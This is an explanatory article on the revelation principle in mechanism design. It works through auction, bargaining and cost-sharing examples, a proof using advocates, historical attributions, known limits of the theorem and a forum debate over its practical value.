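# The revelation principle, and whether an advocate can play the game for you in practice

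## What are mechanisms, types and truthful reports?

The revelation principle is a theorem in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. According to the theorem, if strategic players reach an outcome under some set of rules, a rule-writer could reach the same outcome by asking the players for the truth and carrying out their strategies for them. Economists use it to study auctions, taxation, regulation and voting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the theorem to Allan Gibbard, who formulated a first version in 1973. Several economists then extended it independently, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form in papers between 1979 and 1986. Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Leonid Hurwicz, whose work in 1960 began the field, and Eric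 Maskin.

Much of economic theory takes an institution as given and predicts what will happen in it. Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it, which is why Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*.

### One painting, two bidders

Suppose a seller has one painting, and two people, Ruth and Tomas, want it. It is worth $80 to Ruth and $60 to Tomas, meaning each would pay any price below that amount but none above it. Ruth and Tomas each know only their own value, and the seller knows neither.

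If the seller knew both figures, there would be no need to design anything. As Maskin points out, an auctioneer who knew which buyer valued an asset most could simply award it to that buyer. The seller could ask Ruth and Tomas, but both will wonder what their answers will cost them. So the seller needs rules under which their choices reveal the information.

A set of rules like that is a **mechanism**. It fixes what each player may do and which outcome follows from what they all do. Hurwicz described it as a system in which participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a rule that everyone has seen in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids and the **outcome** is who gets the painting and who pays what. In an election, the outcome is the winning candidate, and for someone having a house built, it is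 the specification of the house and the builder's fee. The designer is whoever chooses the rules, here the seller.

A player's **type** is everything relevant that the player knows privately. For the painting, a single number is enough, so Ruth's type is 80 and Tomas's is 60, but types can contain much more. The term goes back to the economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which uses the example of two firms competing on price. A firm's type in that example covers its production costs, its financial resources and whatever it knows about its competitor.

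Harsanyi used types to avoid an infinite regress. What Ruth should do may depend on what she thinks the painting is worth to Tomas, on what she thinks he thinks it is worth to her, on what she thinks he thinks she thinks, and so on. Harsanyi believed this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress. He treated the situation as if it began with a lottery that assigns each player a type. Each player sees only their own type, but everybody knows the odds. Those odds are the **prior**, the probability distribution from which the players' types come.

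For the painting, suppose the prior is that each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, whatever the other's value is. Ruth knows that her own value is $80, that Tomas's could be anywhere in the range, and that he is equally uncertain about hers. This is a lot to assume. Harsanyi also considered players whose beliefs do not fit any common lottery, but the standard models keep the shared prior and usually assume that the designer knows it too. In his 1981 paper on optimal auctions, Myerson assumed that the seller and the other bidders assign the same probabilities to each bidder's possible values.

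### Strategies and what the designer wants

A **strategy** specifies an action for every type the player might have been. "Bid half of whatever the painting is worth to me" is a strategy because it also determines what Ruth would have bid if her value had been $30, whereas "bid $40" is only an action.

Economists write the designer's plan as a **social choice function**, a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of types. Despite the word "social", the designer may care only about money. Maskin lists two standards for judging an auction: whether the goods reach the people who value them most, and how much revenue the seller raises. A social choice function for the painting might be "the person who values it more gets it and pays what it is worth to the other". If Ruth values the painting at $80 and the other person values it at $60, Ruth gets it for $60.

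A mechanism **implements** a social choice function if the players, each pursuing their own interest, end up at the outcome the function prescribes, whatever their types. In symbols, write *f* for the social choice function, *g* for the rule that turns actions into outcomes, *t*₁ and *t*₂ for the two types, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the strategies. Then the mechanism implements *f* if it has an equilibrium (roughly, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) such that

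*g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), *s*₂(*t*₂)) = *f*(*t*₁, *t*₂) for every *t*₁ and *t*₂.

Some writers, Maskin among them, ask for more and require every equilibrium of the mechanism to give the right outcome.

An implementing mechanism need not ask people what they want. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants to pick oil if they care mostly about the present and gas if they care a good deal about the future. Alice and Bob know which is true, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them, follows their answer if they agree, and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil either way, so she always reports that they care about the future. Bob prefers oil to gas either way, so he always reports the opposite. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and is right half the time.

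Maskin then has Alice choose "Top" or "Bottom" while Bob chooses "Left" or "Right". Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. If they care mostly about the present, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. If they care about the future, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas. In both cases the authority gets the fuel it wanted without either of them reporting anything.

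### The two auctions

In a **first-price sealed-bid auction**, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A **second-price sealed-bid auction** works the same way, except that the winner pays the highest losing bid. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by the economists Ausubel and Milgrom, gives an example with bids of 10 and 8, in which the winner pays 8. William Vickrey analysed this format in 1961, though stamp dealers were already using the same rule for sales by mail in the late 1800s.

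In the second-price auction Ruth should bid exactly 80, and she can work this out without knowing anything about Tomas. If she wins, she pays his bid, *p*, so her own bid determines only whether she buys at that price. She wants to buy if *p* is below 80 and to lose if *p* is above 80, and a bid of 80 ensures both.

Ruth cannot gain by bidding anything other than 80, which is what the painting is worth to her. If she bids 70, the result changes only when the other bid, *p*, is between 70 and 80, and then she misses a painting she would have been glad to buy. If she bids 90, the result changes only when *p* is between 80 and 90, and then she wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her. With more than two bidders, *p* is the highest of the other bids and the same argument holds. The argument assumes that Ruth cares only about the painting and her money, and that she is not colluding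 with anyone.

In the first-price auction, the same bid of 80 is a mistake because she can't gain from it. Even if she wins, she pays $80 for something worth $80 to her. A bid of 70 would leave her $10 better off whenever Tomas bids less than that. She should shade her bid, but the right amount depends on Tomas's bid. If he bids 30, her best bid in whole dollars is 31, and if he bids 60, it is 61, so no single bid is best against everything he might do.

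### What a player has to know

A strategy is **dominant** if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. Bidding one's value is dominant in the second-price auction, so Ruth needs to know only the rules and her own value to choose her bid. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this one of the format's main advantages, because bidders have no reason to spend money finding out about their competitors.

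The first-price auction has no dominant strategy, so predicting its outcome takes a weaker concept. In a **Bayes-Nash equilibrium**, each player's strategy does best on average, given the prior and the others' strategies. Brown University's course notes *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) show that, with two bidders and the prior assumed here, both bidders bidding half their values is such an equilibrium. Ruth then bids $40 and Tomas bids $30, so Ruth gets the painting for $40.

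This requires far more of Ruth. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a player in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium has correct beliefs about how likely each type of opponent is and about the opponents' strategies. So Ruth must know the prior, know that Tomas bids half his value, and be able to work out her best reply. Tomas must do the same for her. If he naively bids his full 60, Ruth's bid of 40 loses a painting she could have won for 61. In the second-price auction, no mistake by Tomas would make her regret bidding 80.

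Designers settle for an equilibrium that requires so much knowledge mostly because dominant strategies are hard to come by. A mechanism must meet stricter conditions if truth-telling has to be best whatever the others report than if it has to be best only on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that, in quite general settings, the only mechanism with dominant strategies is dictatorship, in which one person picked in advance always gets their favourite outcome. Auctions escape this because bidders pay money and, in the simple models, value each dollar the same however much they have.

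### Direct and truthful mechanisms

In a **direct mechanism**, each player's only move is to report a type. Any other mechanism is **indirect**. Both sealed-bid auctions are direct if the possible bids are the same as the possible values, as Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) states. The Japanese auction is indirect. The price rises in small steps, and the auctioneer asks at each step who is still interested, until at most one bidder remains. Bidders may well find it easier to answer a series of yes-or-no questions than to name an exact value.

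A direct mechanism asks players to report their types, but they may not do so honestly. It is **truthful**, or incentive-compatible, when reporting one's true type is an equilibrium. In the stronger sense, honest reporting must be a dominant strategy, while the weaker sense requires only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The second-price auction is truthful in the stronger sense. The first-price auction is direct but not truthful in either sense, because a bidder who expects the other to be honest still does better by bidding below her own value.

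Dishonest reports can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), a leaflet for the general public from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, gives an example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. They announce prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both were honest, the piano would be sold exactly when Peter valued it more than Erika did. But Erika does better by asking for a little more than the piano is worth to her. If she asks for a dollar more, she loses only the sales in which Peter's offer is less than a dollar above her value, and those would have gained her almost nothing. On every other sale she collects fifty cents more. Peter has the same reason to understate what the piano is worth to him.

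The Academy works out the case where values are spread evenly over a range. Even in the best equilibrium, Peter and Erika trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least a quarter of the range. If the range runs from $0 to $1,000, Erika keeps a piano worth $500 to her and $700 to Peter, even though both played sensibly and both would have gained from a sale.

So far, Ruth, Tomas, Erika and Peter have reasoned like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as having complete information about the available options, perfect foresight of the consequences and the means to solve a usually complicated optimisation problem. Herbert Simon introduced the term **bounded rationality** in the 1950s for the way creatures with limited information and limited computing capacity actually decide. Here it means decision-making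 limited by time, attention, computing power or errors of reasoning. It does Ruth little harm in the second-price auction, provided she has followed the argument for bidding 80 or trusts someone who has, but she could easily make a mistake in the first-price auction.

But only Ruth can supply the number 80, her value for the painting. Another person, or a computer program, might be better than she is at working with the prior, predicting Tomas's strategy and calculating the best reply. She could tell this advocate her value and let it choose the bid. Could someone else do the strategic thinking, so that the players need only be honest? And would Ruth then have any reason to lie to the advocate?

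## How does an advocate make honesty the best policy?

Ruth has no reason to lie to an advocate that plays the strategy she would have chosen for herself. If she reports a false value, the advocate makes the move that would suit someone with that value. Ruth could have made that move herself, and it was no better for her than the one she preferred. The revelation principle applies this argument to all the players at once.

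The theorem has one version for each kind of equilibrium:

- If a mechanism implements a social choice function in dominant strategies, then some direct mechanism implements the same function, and honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every player in it.
- If a mechanism implements a social choice function in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, then some direct mechanism implements the same function, and honest reporting by everyone is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of it.

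Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) proved both versions with the same construction in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*. The designer keeps the old mechanism, but players first report their types, and an advocate for each player turns the report into a move.

### The proof

In any equilibrium of any mechanism *g*, Ruth plays *s*₁(*t*₁) when her type is *t*₁, and Tomas plays *s*₂(*t*₂) when his type is *t*₂. These strategies may be complicated and may involve bluffing.

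The designer now asks Ruth and Tomas for their types. Call their reports *r*₁ and *r*₂, which may be true or false. Ruth's advocate plays *s*₁(*r*₁), Tomas's plays *s*₂(*r*₂), and the outcome is whatever the old mechanism gives for those two moves:

*f*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = *g*(*s*₁(*r*₁), *s*₂(*r*₂)).

If both players are honest, the advocates make the same moves that Ruth and Tomas would have made, so the outcome is the same as before. The remaining step is to check that neither player wants to lie.

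Take dominant strategies first. Write *u*₁(*x*) for how much Ruth, whose true type is *t*₁, likes outcome *x*. Because *s*₁(*t*₁) is dominant in the old mechanism,

*u*₁(*g*(*s*₁(*t*₁), *a*₂)) ≥ *u*₁(*g*(*a*₁, *a*₂))

for every move *a*₁ that Ruth might make and every move *a*₂ that Tomas might make. The proof needs only some of these moves. Let *a*₁ be *s*₁(*r*₁), the move her advocate makes if she reports *r*₁, and let *a*₂ be *s*₂(*r*₂), the move Tomas's advocate makes if he reports *r*₂. The inequality becomes

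*u*₁(*f*(*t*₁, *r*₂)) ≥ *u*₁(*f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)).

The left side of the inequality is what Ruth gets if she tells the truth, and the right side is what she gets if she reports anything else. Since the inequality holds for every report Tomas could make, honesty is a dominant strategy for her.

In the Bayes-Nash version, Ruth's strategy does best only on average over the types Tomas might have, and only if Tomas plays *s*₂. If he reports honestly, his advocate plays *s*₂(*t*₂), just as he would have done, so Ruth faces the same odds as in the old mechanism. There, playing *s*₁(*r*₁) instead of *s*₁(*t*₁) would have done no better on average, so she does no better now by reporting *r*₁. The same reasoning applies to Tomas, and to any number of players.

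Myerson (2007) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that lying to the advocate would be like lying to oneself about what to do in the old game, and that in an equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

### The first-price auction with advocates

In the first-price auction for the painting, with both values equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium. So the designer gives Ruth and Tomas advocates that bid half of whatever value they report. Whoever reports the higher value wins the painting and pays half of that reported value.

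Ruth's value is $80. If Tomas is honest, a report of *r* wins whenever his value is below *r*, which happens with probability *r*/100. She then pays *r*/2 for a painting worth $80 to her, so her expected gain is

(*r*/100)(80 − *r*/2).

| Ruth reports | Her advocate bids | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 40% | $60 | $24.00 |
| $60 | $30 | 60% | $50 | $30.00 |
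| $70 | $35 | 70% | $45 | $31.50 |
| $80 | $40 | 80% | $40 | $32.00 |
| $90 | $45 | 90% | $35 | $31.50 |
| $100 | $50 | 100% | $30 | $30.00 |

A low report makes the painting cheaper but loses it too often, and a high report wins more often but at too high a price. The expression multiplies out to 0.8*r* − *r*²/200. Its slope is 0.8 − *r*/100, which is zero at *r* = 80 and falls as *r* rises, so Ruth does best by reporting her true value of $80. The expression also equals 32 − (*r* − 80)²/200, so misreporting by $10 in either direction costs her 50 cents on average, and misreporting by $20 costs her $2. If her value were *v* instead of 80, the maximum would be at *r* = *v*.

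The same arithmetic shows that bidding half is an equilibrium in the ordinary auction. Bidding *b* there is the same as reporting 2*b* here, so Ruth's best bid is $40. Bids above $50 have no equivalent report, but she would never bid that much, because Tomas never bids more than $50.

The advocates have in effect changed the price from the winner's whole report to half of it. The right discount depends on the equilibrium. In *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, the pseudonymous blogger badger (2014) describes a case in which everyone's equilibrium bid is 90% of their value. The direct mechanism then gives the item to the person with the highest value and charges 90% of that value. With this prior, bidders bid 90% of their value when there are ten of them.

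Honesty is best for Ruth only on average. If she knew that Tomas had reported 60, she would report 61 and pay $30.50 instead of $40. Adding advocates to an auction that has no dominant strategy does not create one.

If players have a dominant strategy in the original game, then reporting honestly to their advocates is also a dominant strategy. In a Japanese auction, the price rises, and a bidder should stay in until it reaches their value and then drop out, whatever the others do. If advocates do this for Ruth and Tomas, Tomas's advocate drops out at about $60 and Ruth gets the painting for that price. This is a second-price auction, which Ulle Endriss (2025) describes in the lecture slides *Mechanism Design* as the direct form of an auction with rising bids.

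### An advocate that lies for you

Teachers of the subject sometimes describe the advocate as a program that lies optimally on the player's behalf. Endriss calls it an agent "playing inside the black box on your behalf". Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, call it a "strategy formulator for each agent".

In a trading example from Myerson's lecture, the lying can be literal. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between the two.

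A seller who values an object at $0 faces an honest buyer. If he admits his true value, he sells for $10 half the time and for $50 the other half, which averages $30. If he claims $80, he sells only half the time, when the buyer values the object at $100, but he gets $90, so he lies because that averages $45.

This plan has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is always honest. A buyer who values the object at $100 would rather pay $90 than claim $20 and get nothing. Advocates can play this equilibrium for the buyer and seller. The buyer's advocate repeats her report to the mediator. The seller's advocate tells the mediator "$80" whatever the seller reports, so the seller loses nothing by being honest with his advocate. The object sells for $90 if the buyer values it at $100, and otherwise does not sell.

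With or without advocates, the traders trade in two of the four cases. They would have traded in three if both had been honest with the mediator. Othman and Sandholm call the revelation principle "a free lunch" because truthfulness is valuable and the designer gets it without giving anything up. The players no longer have to work out a strategy, but the seller's advocate now lies for him, and someone had to work out that it was the right lie to tell.

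### Built-in and private advocates

The proof uses **built-in advocates**, which are part of the mechanism and play for everyone. A **private advocate** plays for a single player, and the mechanism's rules stay the same. For example, if Ruth hires an expert to bid for her in an ordinary first-price auction while Tomas writes his own bid, the expert is a private advocate.

Most people who want help with a negotiation or an auction want a private advocate, which the theorem does not directly cover. The theorem compares a mechanism that includes advocates with one that doesn't. When Ruth hires her expert, the seller's mechanism does not change, so there is no second mechanism to compare it with.

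Whether Ruth should be honest with the expert depends on how Tomas plays. Suppose the expert bids half of whatever value Ruth reports, as the built-in advocate did, but Tomas timidly bids only a quarter of his value, and so never more than $25. If Ruth truthfully reports 80, the expert bids $40 and she gains $40. If she reports 50, the expert bids $25, which still wins every time (ties aside), and she gains $55, so she does better by lying to her advocate.

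A better expert would notice Tomas's habit and bid $25 after an honest report of 80. Ruth would then have no reason to lie, because the expert would choose the best bid for the value she reported. But whether honesty is best for her now depends on how well the expert has predicted Tomas's bidding. Tomas may also change his bidding once he learns that she has an expert, or hire one himself. This difficulty doesn't arise in the proof, because the designer takes both strategies from one equilibrium, in which each is a best reply to the other.

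With dominant strategies, Ruth's half of the proof holds on its own. In the second-price auction, bidding her value is best whatever Tomas does, so she should tell the truth to a private advocate that bids the value she reports, even if Tomas has no advocate and plays badly.

### Who found it

The idea began in the study of voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) addresses the conjecture that no voting system can stop voters from getting a better result by misrepresenting their preferences. Gibbard proved it for all significant systems in which chance plays no role. His proof uses games without utilities attached to the outcomes, which he called game forms. A voting system is a game form in which the moves are ballots. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are.

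Several researchers then arrived at the Bayes-Nash version. Leonid Hurwicz had raised the problem of incentives to communicate honestly in 1972, after which, Myerson recalls, "many of us jumped into the breach". Bengt Holmström included the principle in his 1977 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* appeared as a discussion paper that July and as a journal article in 1979. Robert Rosenthal published his version in 1978, Dasgupta and colleagues in April 1979, and Milton Harris and Robert Townsend in 1981. Myerson traces all of these to Gibbard's work and to a 1974 paper by Robert Aumann on players who coordinate through shared signals.

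### When players must also follow advice

So far the advocates have made every move. In many situations they can't, because the player has to do something that nobody else can do or check, such as work hard. Myerson extended the principle to these situations in 1982. In his version, the advocate is a mediator who receives everyone's reports in confidence and then recommends an action to each player. A player might lie to the mediator or ignore the recommendation. Economists call the problem of getting honest reports **adverse selection**, and the problem of getting people to do as they agreed when nobody can watch them **moral hazard**.

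Suppose a manager knows whether a project is easy or hard, and head office does not. Under the firm's present rules, a manager with an easy project says that it is hard. Head office then asks for thirty hours of work a week, and the manager puts in twenty. A mediator who hears that the project is easy can work out that the manager would have called it hard, that head office would have asked for thirty hours, and that the manager would have worked twenty. The mediator therefore recommends twenty. The manager has no reason to lie to the mediator or disobey, because the recommendation already accounts for the lying and disobeying that would have benefited the manager.

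If the manager falsely tells the mediator that the project is hard, the mediator recommends whatever the manager of a hard project would have done. Under the old rules, the manager could already have sent the same report as that manager and done the same work. The manager also learns nothing useful from the lie, because the recommendation contains no information that the manager could not have had that way.

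### Games with several stages

In games that unfold over time, economists usually want a stricter standard than Bayes-Nash equilibrium, called **sequential equilibrium**. It requires players to act sensibly even after a mistake that should never have happened, and to hold beliefs at that point that small slips could explain. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) showed in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that the revelation principle can fail under this standard.

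Their example has two players and a mediator. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and C costs her so much that it is never worth choosing. She then privately sees the result of a coin toss. The mediator chooses A or B, and Player 1 gains 1 if her choice differs from his. Player 2 learns only whether the two choices matched, and may then punish Player 1, which costs her 1. Punishing also costs Player 2 something, except when Player 1 chose C and the coin came up heads.

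The mediator wants to pick A or B at random, tell Player 1 the result, and have her choose it, with no punishment. She would rather choose the other one, so Player 2 must be ready to punish her if her choice differs from the mediator's. He will punish her only if he is certain that she chose C and the coin came up heads.

If the mediator can only collect reports and recommend actions that players will follow, Player 2 can never be certain that Player 1 chose C and the coin came up heads. The mediator cannot recommend C, because Player 1 would not obey. So if she chose C, she did so against the mediator's advice, and she would then report whatever made punishment least likely, whichever way the coin fell. When the mediator tells Player 2 to punish, the probability that she chose C and the coin came up heads is therefore at most one half, so he refuses and the threat of punishment fails.

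The mediator can fix this with one extra message to Player 1, a "free pass" promising that he will almost certainly disregard what she reports later. With a free pass, she has no reason to hide a mistake. When the mediator tells Player 2 to punish, Player 2 can now believe that the mediator issued a pass by accident, that Player 1 chose C by accident and honestly reported heads, and that the mediator then made another mistake. Player 2 is willing to punish if he believes this. The mediator never issues the pass in equilibrium, but the threat of punishment works only because he could issue one.

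The principle can fail only in games with several players, several stages, and both private information and hidden actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that it holds for sequential equilibrium in games with a single player, in games where the only problem is private information, and in games where the only problem is hidden actions. It therefore holds for ordinary auctions. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that, even where the principle fails, a designer can find every achievable outcome by considering only honest reports and obedient players, as long as the designer uses the weaker Nash standard and rules out actions that no reasonable belief could justify. Producing some of those outcomes may still take an extra message like the free pass.

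### What the proof requires

Dasgupta and colleagues found that the Bayes-Nash version also depends on what the players' beliefs are about. In the proof, Ruth has beliefs about Tomas's type and works out his bid from them. His type stays the same when the designer changes the rules, so her beliefs still apply. If her beliefs were instead directly about his bids, perhaps because she had watched him at other auctions, they would change with the rules, and it might be impossible to turn the old mechanism into a direct one. They also constructed a case in which the principle fails for players who judge each move by its worst possible result, when several moves are equally safe.

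For the standard versions, the proof relies on these conditions:

- The advocates know the rules of the original mechanism and the strategy that every type of every player would use. In the Bayes-Nash version this takes a correct prior, and if there are several equilibria, the advocates and the players must all have the same one in mind.
- Players can report their whole type, at no cost, without seeing each other's reports first.
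- The advocates can work out the right move for any type that a player might report.
- The players reason well enough to have played the equilibrium themselves, and to see that honesty is now their best policy.
- The advocates stick to the announced strategies after seeing the reports, and nobody uses the reports for anything else. This is the designer's commitment.
- Players care only about the outcome, so that the painting at $40 is worth the same to Ruth whether she or her advocate made the bid.
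- In the Bayes-Nash version, all the other players are honest with their advocates too.

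## Is the principle a recipe for real institutions or a statement of what is possible?

Many economists use truthful mechanisms to find out which outcomes any rules could produce. Once they find a good outcome, they can produce it with quite different rules. The proof seems to support a broader conclusion, that a designer might as well build the truthful mechanism, because built-in advocates give the same outcome as the original rules and spare the players from working out a strategy.

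Brown University's lecture notes come close to treating the principle as a practical recipe, because they present it as a way to transform any mechanism into a truthful direct one, which leaves each player with a decision instead of a game. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes a narrower view, saying that direct mechanisms are "not intended as descriptions of real-world institutions" and are useful because they are relatively easy to analyse.

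### An argument on a forum

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued over this question in 2010 in the comments on a post called *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium*. One commenter loved the principle after reading about it in *Fun and Games*, a textbook by the economist Ken Binmore. Someone selling a house could hold a first-price, second-price or rising-bid auction. They could also charge an entry fee, set a minimum bid or even plant people in the room to push the price up. The commenter wrote that the principle gives the seller a rigorous way to search all of these options for the best one, which depends on the seller's prior beliefs.

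Selling a painting shows how a search through imaginary mechanisms can lead to one that any auction house could run. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, an ordinary second-price auction brings in $33.33 on average. In his 1981 paper on optimal auctions, Myerson searched all possible mechanisms by considering only truthful direct ones. For these bidders, the best mechanism is a second-price auction with a minimum price of $50. The seller then keeps the painting a quarter of the time, when both values are below $50, but average revenue rises to $41.67. If values ran up to $200, the best minimum would be $100.

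Another commenter explained the principle with a trusted arbitrator. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1 and a draw or a loss earns nothing, players who choose at random each win a third of the time. If an arbitrator randomly picks a result other than a draw and privately tells each player what to play, each wins half the time and neither gains by disobeying. The commenter claimed that even if one player has arthritis that makes one of the moves painful, and only that player knows which, some equilibrium still exists in which both players confide in the arbitrator and follow its instructions.

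This commenter also wanted the arbitrator's method to be simple, because the players would have to understand it before they could trust it. The theorem doesn't require simplicity. Anyone who wants to build an arbitrator should take the concern seriously, but someone who only wants to know what an arbitrator could achieve can imagine one as complicated as they like.

In a blunt reply to the admirer of Binmore, a sceptic doubted that the principle has "much to say about practical mechanisms" and said that, as a seller, they would never use the "best possible" one. The sceptic argued that mechanisms from this theory often lack in use the properties their designers had proved, and that one with the highest possible revenue on paper might bring in nothing. The sceptic's example was a mechanism by the economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, which on paper gives a much stronger guarantee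 than the revelation principle preserves. In tests, the sceptic said, it basically never works unless the players want it to.

The sceptic mainly objected to the assumption that rational players end up at a Nash equilibrium, which the sceptic thought had little evidence behind it. A defender answered that game theory tells you how to play well provided everyone else already plays as the theory describes, and conceded that this is an odd sort of validity. The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument, but the objection applies to far more than the revelation principle. It applies equally to the prediction that Ruth and Tomas will bid half their values in an ordinary first-price auction, a format people used long before anyone proved the theorem.

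### What Myerson wanted from it

Myerson has mostly used the principle to find limits on what institutions can achieve. Economists had always accepted that a society cannot hand out more than it has. In his Nobel lecture he adds a second limit, that people will not share what they know, or work hard when nobody can see them, unless they have a reason to. The revelation principle lets economists write this limit as inequalities like those in the proof. If no truthful mechanism satisfies them for some outcome, no institution can produce that outcome in equilibrium. Myerson uses these constraints to explain why real economies so often waste opportunities, and his explanation holds even if nobody in those economies uses a direct mechanism.

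Few people use a direct mechanism in practice. Markets and firms rarely gather everything people know in one place, and badger gives several reasons a designer might not want to. Types can be too complex to communicate, people may care about their privacy, and they may not trust the operator to keep to the rules.

The principle appeals to theorists because it makes the search for a mechanism manageable. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 award describes the approach as a "seemingly roundabout method" that solved design problems otherwise too hard to attempt. badger's doctoral adviser complained that people in the field had come to confuse the principle with all of mechanism design.

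### Two housemates and a $300 paint job

badger's own example shows the theorist's use of the principle at work. Jack and Jill share a house and could have a room painted for $300. Each privately knows what a painted room is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. They should paint whenever the two values add up to at least $300. They want a procedure that does this, covers the bill, and never leaves either of them worse off for having agreed to it.

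By the revelation principle, they need only look at procedures in which both write down a value and have no reason to lie. In one such procedure, they paint if the two reports total at least $300, and each pays $300 minus whatever the other wrote. As in the second-price auction, honesty is a dominant strategy because Jack's report affects whether they paint but not the price he pays if they do. Suppose the room is worth $120 to him and he writes $150. The exaggeration changes the outcome only if Jill writes between $150 and $180, and then he pays between $120 and $150 for a room worth $120 to him.

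The housemates' payments may not cover the cost of the painting. With values of $240 and $180, Jack pays $120 and Jill pays $60, which leaves them $120 short. If both values are $300, neither pays anything. Somebody outside the house has to make up the difference, and two housemates who each value the room at $10 could agree to write $300 and have it painted entirely at that person's expense. The sceptic on LessWrong raised this objection to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the family that includes this procedure, arguing that even weak collusion between two players destroys its guarantee.

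Adding a flat charge of $150 each, whether or not they paint, solves the budget problem and keeps honesty a dominant strategy. But Jack and Jill, who value the painted room at $240 and $180, then pay $270 and $210. Each loses $30, even though the room was well worth painting. If neither cares about the room, they pay $300 between them and it stays unpainted.

### Why no procedure works

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied one seller and one buyer with independent private values, where it is uncertain beforehand whether they should trade. They proved in 1983 that no mechanism has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, need no outside money, and never expect to lose by taking part.

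The housemates are in the same position as a buyer and a seller. Jill could hire the painter herself and charge Jack. Her net cost would be $300 minus what the painted room is worth to her, which only she knows. Jack would be a buyer with a private value.

For the housemates, the proof takes only a little arithmetic. If any procedure did everything they want, a truthful direct mechanism would do it too. In that mechanism, if Jack's value is *v*, they paint whenever Jill's value is at least 300 − *v*, which happens with probability *v*/300.

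A Jack who values a painted room at $201 could write "200". He would then have the same two-thirds chance of a painted room as a Jack who values it at $200, and make the same payments. But he would be a dollar better off whenever the room was painted, so lying would give him about 67 cents more, on average, than the $200 Jack gets. To keep him honest, the mechanism must give him at least that much more for telling the truth.

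The same holds at every value. Adding up the steps from zero, with each step made very small, shows that Jack must gain at least *v*²/600 on average if his value is *v*. This minimum is $54 at a value of $180, $96 at $240 and $150 at $300. Averaged over all his possible values, it is $50. Jill must also gain at least $50, so the mechanism must give them at least $100 in total.

Painting does not create that much. They paint half the time, and when they do, their combined values exceed the bill by $100 on average, so the average gain is only $50. Any procedure under which they paint exactly when they should therefore falls $50 short on average, the same shortfall as when each pays $300 minus the other's report.

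### The best they can do

Since Jack and Jill cannot have everything, the next step is to look for the truthful mechanism that loses least. According to badger, if honesty must be a dominant strategy, the best mechanism is a vote in which they paint if both values are above $150, and each pays $150. If honesty need only be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, they can do slightly better by painting when their values total more than $375. Each then pays $150, and the one with the higher value gives the other a third of the difference between their values.

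| Rule | How often they paint | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it is worth it (needs a subsidy) | 50% | $50.00 |
| Values total more than $375 | 28% | $42.19 |
| Both values above $150 | 25% | $37.50 |

The $375 threshold is $75 above the cost, a quarter of the range of values. The same gap keeps Erika from selling her piano to Peter in the Academy's example.

This rule would be hard to come up with and hard to explain to a housemate, but a simple bidding game gives the same result. Jack and Jill each write down a bid. If the bids cover the $300, they paint and split any excess equally. If Jack bids $200 and Jill bids $150, the excess is $50, so he pays $175 and she pays $125.

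In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of their value plus $25. With values of $240 and $180, Jack bids $185 and Jill bids $145. The bids total $330, which is $30 more than the cost, so each gets $15 back, and Jack pays $170 and Jill $130. Under the $375 rule, they also paint, because their values total $420. Jack pays half the $300 cost plus a third of the $60 difference in their values, and Jill pays half minus the same amount, which again comes to $170 and $130. The two rules give the same result for every pair of values, because the bids total at least $300 exactly when the values total at least $375.

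The equilibrium can be checked from Jack's side. Jill's bids are equally likely to be anywhere from $25 to $225. If Jack's value is $240 and he bids *b*, his average gain is

((*b* − 75)/200) × (221.25 − 0.75*b*).

This is largest at *b* = 185, where he gains about $45.38. An honest bid of $240 would get the room painted more often but reduce his gain to $34.03.

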